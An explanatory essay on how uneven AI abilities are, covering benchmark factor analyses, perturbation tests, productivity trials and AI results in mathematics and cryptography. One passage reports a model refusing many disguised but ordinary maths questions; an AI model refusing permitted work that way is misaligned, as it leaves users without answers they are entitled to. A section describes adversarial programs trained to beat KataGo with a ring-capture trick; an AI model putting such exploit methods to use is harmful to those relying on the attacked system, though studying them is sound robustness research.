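The strongest evidence against the idea that AI abilities are uneven comes from comparing many models at once. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. If the pattern is strong enough, a single number for each person predicts most of their results. Statisticians call that number a common factor and measure its strength by the share of the variance in scores that it accounts for. In people the share is typically 40% to 60%.

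A single factor often accounts for more of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores than in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

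Progress over time explains part of this. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will rank models released years apart in the same order. But when Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the common factor still accounted for 77%. So even among models of the same age, one that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too.

Epoch AI found the same pattern with rankings. The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in exactly the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same category.

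In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. Three factors described the results better than one. They corresponded roughly to reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word, and together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so the same training may improve one ability and weaken another. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, and 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis.

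Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. New models also score close to the maximum on old tests, and the small remaining differences may be mostly luck.

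His other argument for hidden specialisation relies on a negative correlation that his method would produce however specialised the models were. After subtracting the common factor, he found that models with a surplus on one test tended to have a deficit on others, with an average correlation of −0.24. The factor gives all five tests almost equal weight, so each model's surpluses and deficits have to roughly cancel out. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

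Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at a more varied set of benchmarks, including office work, computer games and video. The main factor explained only about half the variance in scores. The second factor was much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

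The post offers two explanations for the main factor. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it raises scores on everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The Claude pattern slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and Claude didn't become outstanding at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence. It suggests that developers' heavy investment in specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could also improve other abilities.

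### Rising together without becoming even

Models can have very uneven abilities however strong the common factor in their scores. Suppose three models complete 50, 100 and 200 mathematics tasks in a week, and 5, 10 and 20 household planning tasks, while a person completes 100 of each. The models' two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model completes ten times as many mathematics tasks as planning tasks, and the best one completes twice as many mathematics tasks as the person but a fifth as many planning tasks.

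The correlation misses the tenfold difference between mathematics and planning because its calculation subtracts the average score on each test and divides by the spread. The standardized scores show which models are better than others, but not whether any model is better at mathematics than at planning, or better than a person at either.

The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. A model that scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another fits the index perfectly if its index value predicts those scores. Its profile could still be very uneven by human standards if people find the two benchmarks equally hard.

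Models can have different strengths even when their scores across domains are strongly correlated. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* reports a test in which 30 versions of 19 models had to keep suggesting new ideas until they repeated themselves or stopped making sense. Scores on general and scientific questions had a correlation of 0.76, but the models ranked differently on the two, with OpenAI's doing relatively better on the general questions and Anthropic's on the scientific ones. The stronger models also varied more from one question to the next, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. Some of this difference in variation is inevitable, since a model that averages two ideas per question has little room to vary.

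The choice of tests also limits what these studies can show. All five of Krakauer's main benchmarks resemble school or university work, and none involves looking after a house or remembering events from the previous week. The factor was weaker in Epoch AI's more varied collection of benchmarks, although the models and methods also differed.

The common factor matters more for how long the mixed stage will last. In the invented example, planning would reach the human level of 100 when mathematics reached 1,000. If real scores keep rising together like this, even the weak abilities will eventually reach human level, and the others will by then have the surplus that Grace described. If developers have to fund each ability separately, those nobody funds could stay behind much longer.

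### Whether the gaps close

Some large gaps have closed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in small game-like worlds without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of these worlds, and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

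The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that part of the gap came from how the model was connected to the test. A person doesn't need an adapted set-up, so the lower score is a better guide to how the model copes with something unfamiliar, and the higher score to what it can do once engineers have adapted the set-up for it. Either score makes out of date the August 2026 statement by Mineault and colleagues that models struggled with the ARC tests even with a lot of computing power.

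Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, have risen similarly. Phan and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

But of these two improvements, only the one on ARC-AGI-3 brought the mixed stage closer to its end, because that benchmark measured something that people could do and AI couldn't. Hardly anyone could answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam in more than a field or two, and an ordinary adult would probably not have beaten the 8%. The rise to 74.2% therefore extended AI's lead over most people and made the profile more uneven.

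A test with a low maximum score can make abilities look as if they are converging. In the two-task example from Morris and colleagues, Google's older Gemini model scored 41% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 13.2 on the AIME mathematics competition, while the newer one scored 75% and 14.25. In human standard deviations, the gain was 1.49 on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics, so the gap between the two shrank from about 3.0 to 1.8. But the AIME has only 15 questions, and a perfect score is just 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. The older model was already at 1.99, so the newer one could have gained at most about 0.5, however good at mathematics it had become.

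Other differences have lasted. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. Mineault and colleagues found another lasting difference in long computer tasks, which they measured by how long each would take a person. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on 4-minute tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos succeeded half the time on 16-hour tasks, which are 240 times as long. But success still fell with task length in almost the same way. A model of either generation that succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks will succeed half the time on five-hour tasks. People who succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks would succeed half the time on tasks of about 25 hours, perhaps because they notice their mistakes and change course.

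Mineault and colleagues call this a gap with humans that hasn't closed since GPT-4. Mythos does fail in a different pattern from people, but it completes more of the 16-hour tasks. In the human data they use, people succeeded on those tasks only about 20% of the time.

### How people choose the tests

The ARC tests and Humanity's Last Exam were both designed so that AI models would score low at first. The ARC tests use puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention.

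Benchmarks designed to expose a model's weaknesses exaggerate both the gaps in AI abilities and the speed at which they close. If a model can do 950 of 1,000 everyday tasks, it will score zero on a benchmark built from the other 50. If the next model can also do 40 of those 50, the benchmark score jumps to 80%, but the success rate across all 1,000 tasks rises only from 95% to 99%.

The tests that companies publish may have the opposite bias. Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks that appeared in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They had an AI model sort these by the least-developed ability that each one tests, using a list that divides mental abilities into those AI has mastered, those where it has made some progress, and those that researchers have rarely explored. They ran the model 50 times to see whether the results were stable. Almost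 all the benchmarks fell into the middle group. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 (an earlier set of puzzles) and a customer service test. Empathy, lifelong learning and the ability to monitor one's own work were largely missing.

They also give an example of a weakness that such tests can miss. They asked three leading models, ten times each, to write a web application for practising three chess endgames in which White can win in one move. The models can write hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they put on the board were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The model had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer would probably have had more trouble with the board, but would have checked that the puzzles worked.

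Wei observed that benchmarks also rarely include tasks that are hard to score, so the published record is a poor guide to how uneven AI is overall. It is still enough to establish that AI is uneven, because that requires only a few clear contrasts within one model, and there are many.

A fairer estimate would need tasks that nobody had chosen with AI in mind. Official surveys of occupations contain thousands of work activities, and researchers could draw a few hundred at random, test people and models on them, and repeat the tests each year. Morris and colleagues note that such lists can be too long to be practical and that jobs change over time. Even so, a random sample would avoid the bias introduced by benchmark-makers, who have an interest in seeing models fail, and by companies, which have an interest in seeing them succeed.

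### The human yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A critic could conclude that the unevenness comes from measuring AI against human abilities, not from AI itself. If tests were based on machine abilities, people would look uneven, with excellent manual dexterity and very poor arithmetic.

The early forecasts were about how machines would compare with people. Such comparisons are still factual, even though they use human abilities as the reference point. An employer deciding whether to give a job to a person or a model needs to know how the two compare.

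A more technical version of the objection concerns the units of benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in score can represent a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. This is a serious problem for any claim about how uneven a model is, including the standard deviations in Morris and colleagues' index and Prunty and colleagues' estimated levels. The invented example of mathematics and planning avoids this problem only because it counts finished tasks.

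The basic claim that AI abilities are uneven still holds, because it depends only on whether the model or people do better on each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human average in the mathematics competition and below it on the puzzles. Rescaling either test would not change this, as long as better performances still received higher scores.

The choice of which people to compare a model with can matter more than the choice of units. Entrants in a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than most adults, so Morris and colleagues compared the model with experts on one task and with ordinary people on the other. If they had used ordinary adults for both, the model's lead in mathematics would have been larger and its profile more uneven.

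The profile that benchmarks show also depends on which abilities they test. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from differences between people, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly all adults share to the same degree. Employers are most likely to be surprised when a machine lacks an ability of this kind. The theory also leaves out things that no person can do, such as reading a thousand pages in a minute. Tests based on human abilities may therefore miss some of AI's deepest weaknesses and greatest strengths.

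## Controlled experiments on models and on people who use them

A model can get a high benchmark score because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programming benchmark where GPT-4 did exceptionally well on questions published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Researchers can check for this by changing a question slightly and seeing whether the model still gets it right.

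Mitchell expects AI models to do badly on such checks. She writes that a person's ability at one thing often predicts their ability at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI. If she is right, a capability profile is much less useful than it looks, because a model's score on one task does little to predict how it will do on similar tasks.

### Irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

Mitchell's main example comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic that requires only adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. They turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Then they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

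In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

All 25 models did worse when the problems contained an irrelevant statement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

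| Model | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning logically. The details in school math problems usually matter to the answer, so a model trained on thousands of such problems is likely to use even an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis being smaller than average.

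But a person might also assume that the details are there for a reason. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The models left out the donated items, and a sensible person might do the same. o1-preview's answer to a problem about school supplies is harder to excuse. The problem gives the current prices, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks for the total now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

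*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun, tested how much of the drop comes from ambiguity, using GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant statements, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem whose added statement a reasonable person might use in the calculation, which left 117. On those, accuracy fell by two points at most, which could be chance. This was also true of GPT-4o, so the drop disappeared because of the choice of statements, not because the models had improved.

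Because an AI decided which statements were irrelevant, the filtering may have kept mainly those that an AI finds easy to ignore. Opus, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the statements, while GPT-5.5 had kept 12%. The drop disappeared with either selection. The best check would be to give people the same questions, because if they also subtract the small kiwis, the mistake isn't peculiar to AI. Neither study reports any human scores.

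There is better evidence that newer models have improved. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, changed the same 100 problems in seven ways. With irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, scored about 97% and 95%, each within two points of its score on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, fell from 89% to 68%.

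Mirzadeh and colleagues had also reported that scores fell when they changed only the names and numbers. This finding was weaker from the start, since GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

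### Other changes to the same problems

Newer models mostly ignore irrelevant sentences, but they still do badly when a problem rests on something impossible. Golsefid rewrote some of the 100 problems so that nobody could answer them. The models pointed out missing essential information more than 90% of the time, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini noticed impossible premises only 7% or 8% of the time. To give an invented example, if told that a woman works 30 hours a day and asked how many hours she works in a week, the models would typically multiply and answer 210.

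Most adults would probably notice a 30-hour day, but people miss false premises too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. Golsefid tested no people, and another AI graded the models' answers, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

Typing errors are a simpler test, since people can usually understand text that contains them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that realistic keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 points on average in its "thinking" mode, which works through a problem step by step. That was the largest drop among the leading systems in the study. In Golsefid's tests, o4-mini's score did not fall when the problems contained misspellings and other noise. The two studies used different models and different errors, so their results don't necessarily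 conflict, but neither can be generalized to all typing errors.

A model can score lower for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. The leading closed models mostly still solved them, while some open models fell to zero on the harder disguises. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer many of the disguised questions. A refusal is no more useful than a reasoning failure to someone who needs the answer, but an engineer would fix it differently.

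### Counting what is in a picture

Moravec thought that seeing would be much harder for machines than reasoning, and models have done strikingly badly on some tests of simple vision. For *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues drew 1,800 plain charts and asked models to count how many times two bent lines crossed. The answer was always zero, one or two, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 42% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 43%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but didn't test any.

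Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 91% on a benchmark of questions about ordinary charts. Apparently it could read the trend in a chart but could not reliably tell whether two of the lines met. All the models did worse when the lines were close together.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked for the cause. In a typical model of this kind, one part turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another part, a language model, uses those numbers to answer. For two small open models, they trained a simple statistical program to count the crossings from the numbers alone, and it was right more than 99% of the time. So the numbers contained the information, but the language model wasn't using it. If the same is true of larger models, engineers may be able to fix the problem without inventing a better way to turn pictures into numbers.

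Researchers were still using this test in 2026, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)*, a web page that collects scores, lists 73% in March 2026 for a model without special help and 90.5% with a method called SEVEX. The page omits the model's name, so the 73% is weak evidence about the best models of that year.

In October 2025, students on an AI course in Switzerland wrote questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models got wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made from 235 of these questions. The table shows how often four models answered them correctly.

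| Model | Written questions | Questions about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The newer models did much better on both kinds of question. Part of the improvement may come from how the students chose the questions, since tests built from models' failures exaggerate later progress. GPT-5, which was already available in October 2025, got 71% of the written questions right, so many of the students' examples were not reliable failures at the time.

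Counting objects in pictures remained difficult. The best model got 57% of those questions right, though there were only 21. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 75% of the pictures with the fewest objects but only 20% of those with the most. People also lose count in crowded pictures, but they can point at each object in turn.

These results also bear on Aschenbrenner's idea that many gaps come from models being "hobbled" by a lack of tools. Santelmo and colleagues let some models write and run programs while answering the written questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points, but GPT-5.4 lost five. The programs were often correct, but the models sometimes made mistakes when copying the question's text into them.

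### A blind spot in Go

Some experiments of this type involve Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning in any way it could.

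The attacking program learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the stones. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above that of the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. But the attacker was bad at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

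The attacking program was a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, was the first person to copy its strategy. He studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public website. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding some of these ring positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of defence, including a different design for the program. Newly trained attackers overcame all three, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. These results all predate 2025, so they don't establish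 that the best Go programs of 2026 have the same weakness.

The KataGo experiments show that a program can have a serious gap even within the skill it is best at. This differs from the unevenness between domains that the early writers predicted, because KataGo is a narrow system. The gap hardly affected ordinary players, who had used KataGo for years, apparently without finding it, but such gaps matter a great deal when somebody is trying to make a system fail. Toner lists such attempts as one cause of uneven performance.

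People may have such blind spots too. The attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. Nobody can play millions of games against a human champion who forgets each one, so nobody knows what an attacker would find. Unlike that copy, though, a champion who lost to the ring trick once would probably watch for it in the next game.

### Whether success on one task predicts success on a similar one

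Mitchell cites the Apple study by Mirzadeh and colleagues to support her claim that success on one task doesn't predict success on a similar one, but the study's results suggest otherwise. Its 25 models rank in almost the same order on plain arithmetic as on arithmetic with an irrelevant statement added, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Several of the 25 are versions of the same model, which may make the match look a little closer than it is.

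Santelmo and colleagues found a similar pattern with their students' questions. Models that scored high on a general index of AI ability also tended to do well on questions chosen to make models fail. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established vision benchmarks but did worse on the simple tests of lines and shapes. Still, someone choosing between two models can learn a lot from how they do on a similar task.

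Mitchell's claim holds up better when applied to a single model. GPT-4o's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 95% to 63% when a few extra details were added, whereas a person who started at 95% would presumably do nearly as well. Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 30% of the time but overlapping pentagons only 2% of the time, although a person who can count one can count the other. So it is risky to assume that a model that succeeds at a task will also succeed at a slightly different version, even if it is the best model available.

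This problem seems to be shrinking, at least for written questions. Santelmo and colleagues asked each question four times, which also measured the models' consistency. On questions it got right at least once, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 79% of its attempts, compared with 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who sees the newer model answer one of these questions correctly therefore has more reason to expect a correct answer next time. But the repeated questions were identical, and a model that answers them consistently could still fail when the wording changes.

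### Consultants with and without AI

These tests don't measure how much the failures matter at work. A company might never give a model an impossible problem, or an employee might notice the mistake before it did any harm. Randomised trials can measure the practical effect. Researchers decide by chance who may use AI, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from existing differences between people who like using it and people who don't.

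The best-known trial is the 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". Its 758 participants were about 7% of Boston Consulting Group's consultants at their level. Each first did a task without AI to measure their existing skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

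About half the consultants worked on a project that the researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at. They had to come up with a new shoe for a neglected group of customers and then complete 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average at the start improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

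The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet they were given seemed complete, but interviews with the company's staff contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked alone chose the right brand, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

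The introduction to GPT-4 didn't protect consultants from this. About 60% of those who received it chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 without it. Graders also rated advice written with GPT-4 more highly, even when it recommended the wrong brand, so a client would have had little warning of the mistake. In Gans's model, users likewise can't see where a system is unreliable.

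The experiment is strong evidence that a system with serious gaps can still be very useful, which supports the claim that such systems would matter. It doesn't show how often AI does harm. The researchers chose one task because they knew GPT-4 would fail at it, so averaging the 19-point loss on that task with the gains on the shoe project wouldn't give the overall effect on a consultant's work.

The frontier has also moved since then. GPT-4 was the best model available in the spring of 2023, and later models may well solve the case about the brands. Researchers could easily check this by giving the same case to each new model, but they would need a new trial to find out whether people have become better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

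### Programmers with and without AI

Trials with programmers have had very different results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to write the same small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on a more complex task, typical of a large company. AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

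METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

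The developers expected AI to reduce their task time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI had actually increased their task time by 19%.

The freelancers gained and METR's developers lost, even though METR's developers had the newer models. The type of work is a more likely reason than the quality of the AI. The web server was a small, self-contained program that anyone could describe in a few sentences. METR's developers worked on large projects with high standards, and they already knew things about those projects that nobody had written down. This is consistent with Toner's view that missing context is one cause of uneven performance. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the developers also spent extra time checking and correcting the AI's suggestions.

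If that explanation is right, whether AI helps depends on the worker as well as the task. The same suggestion could save a newcomer to the project an hour but waste ten minutes for the person who wrote most of the code. The trial had only 16 developers, though, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

The participants' mistaken beliefs may be the more lasting result. The consultants couldn't tell when GPT-4's answers about the brands were misleading, and the developers couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down on their own projects. Survey respondents' estimates of how much time AI saves them could therefore be badly wrong. Becker and colleagues could detect the developers' error only because they had timed similar tasks without AI.

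METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true effect could have been between 38% less and 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. AI may have made no difference in either group, but both estimates are speedups, whereas the first trial had found a 19% slowdown a few months earlier.

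METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left certain tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the follow-up likely underestimated how much time AI saved. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

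## What AI systems have done in use and in research

Trials like METR's take months, and the models change before the results come out. Reports of what AI systems have done outside such studies are less controlled but more up to date. They also cover work that researchers can't easily turn into a test, such as proving a theorem no mathematician has proved, or running a shop.

### Open problems in mathematics

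AI's most important results in mathematics came within about six months of each other. OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time such a model had settled a fairly famous problem, according to Understanding AI. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for flowing liquids and gases. This took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI published results on 372 more problems on October 6, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20.

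A list of famous successes doesn't show how common they are, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. In the previous six months, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

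Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage of reflecting what interests mathematicians rather than what AI companies chose to announce. But it doesn't measure difficulty, because a problem in a field with many researchers will get more mentions than an equally hard one in a field with few.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general statement. The suspicion arose because a computer can search through so many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

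That release also gives some idea of how often the model failed. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open (quoted in part in Mowshowitz 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). Leech and colleagues report full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. That is a high rate, since experts had worked on many of the problems for decades.

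OpenAI has not released data about the problems that the model couldn't solve. Those data would help to test the claim that AI ability is uneven even within mathematics. The model's ability would be uneven if it solved some of the problems that mathematicians consider hardest but failed on many they consider easier. If it failed mainly on the hardest problems, its ability would follow the human pattern.

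The results were also cheap. Each one took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If their estimate leaves out failed attempts, and each of those cost as much as a successful one, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher. That is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

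People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than to most of the October results, which a model produced after one prompt. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, and that Claude then went far ahead. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together.

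### Hardness assumptions and cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists study how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and after decades without finding a much faster one, researchers hypothesized that none exists. They assumed something similar about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points.

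*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) uses an algorithm that Claude discovered to refute the hypotheses that 3SUM requires roughly quadratic time and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) roughly cubic time. The algorithm lowers the exponents in the running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into a search for triangles in a network, and had taken this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. Claude found a faster way to find them in certain lopsided networks, so the same conversions now give faster algorithms for both problems.

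Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, and failed. After Claude succeeded, they simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. Claude then checked the main results in Lean.

For a list of a billion numbers, n to the power of 1.9992 is only about 1.6% less than n², even if the new method has no overheads. The saving would reach half only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The discovery overturns a belief that a whole field relied on, but by itself it will not make computers noticeably faster.

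OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof on November 23 that VP and VNP are different, settling a conjecture from 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the question with two formulas for a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. They look almost the same, but people know a fast way to calculate only the determinant. The proofs show that this difference is real, not just a result of nobody having found a fast method for the permanent. A day later OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying two square tables of numbers is exactly 2.25, answering a question open since 1969.

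The same two companies each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi about 25 years ago, is helping to organise an independent review of both claims. He would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain the thinking behind it. *Shock, vindication, regret*, in The Standard, reports that he expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining, "until next year, when AI progresses further."

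In cryptography, AI's results had consequences outside the field more quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage, and finding it early probably prevented some.

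On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers, all on lattice cryptography. Many governments and companies plan to rely on this family of methods once quantum computers can break today's codes. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the main US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

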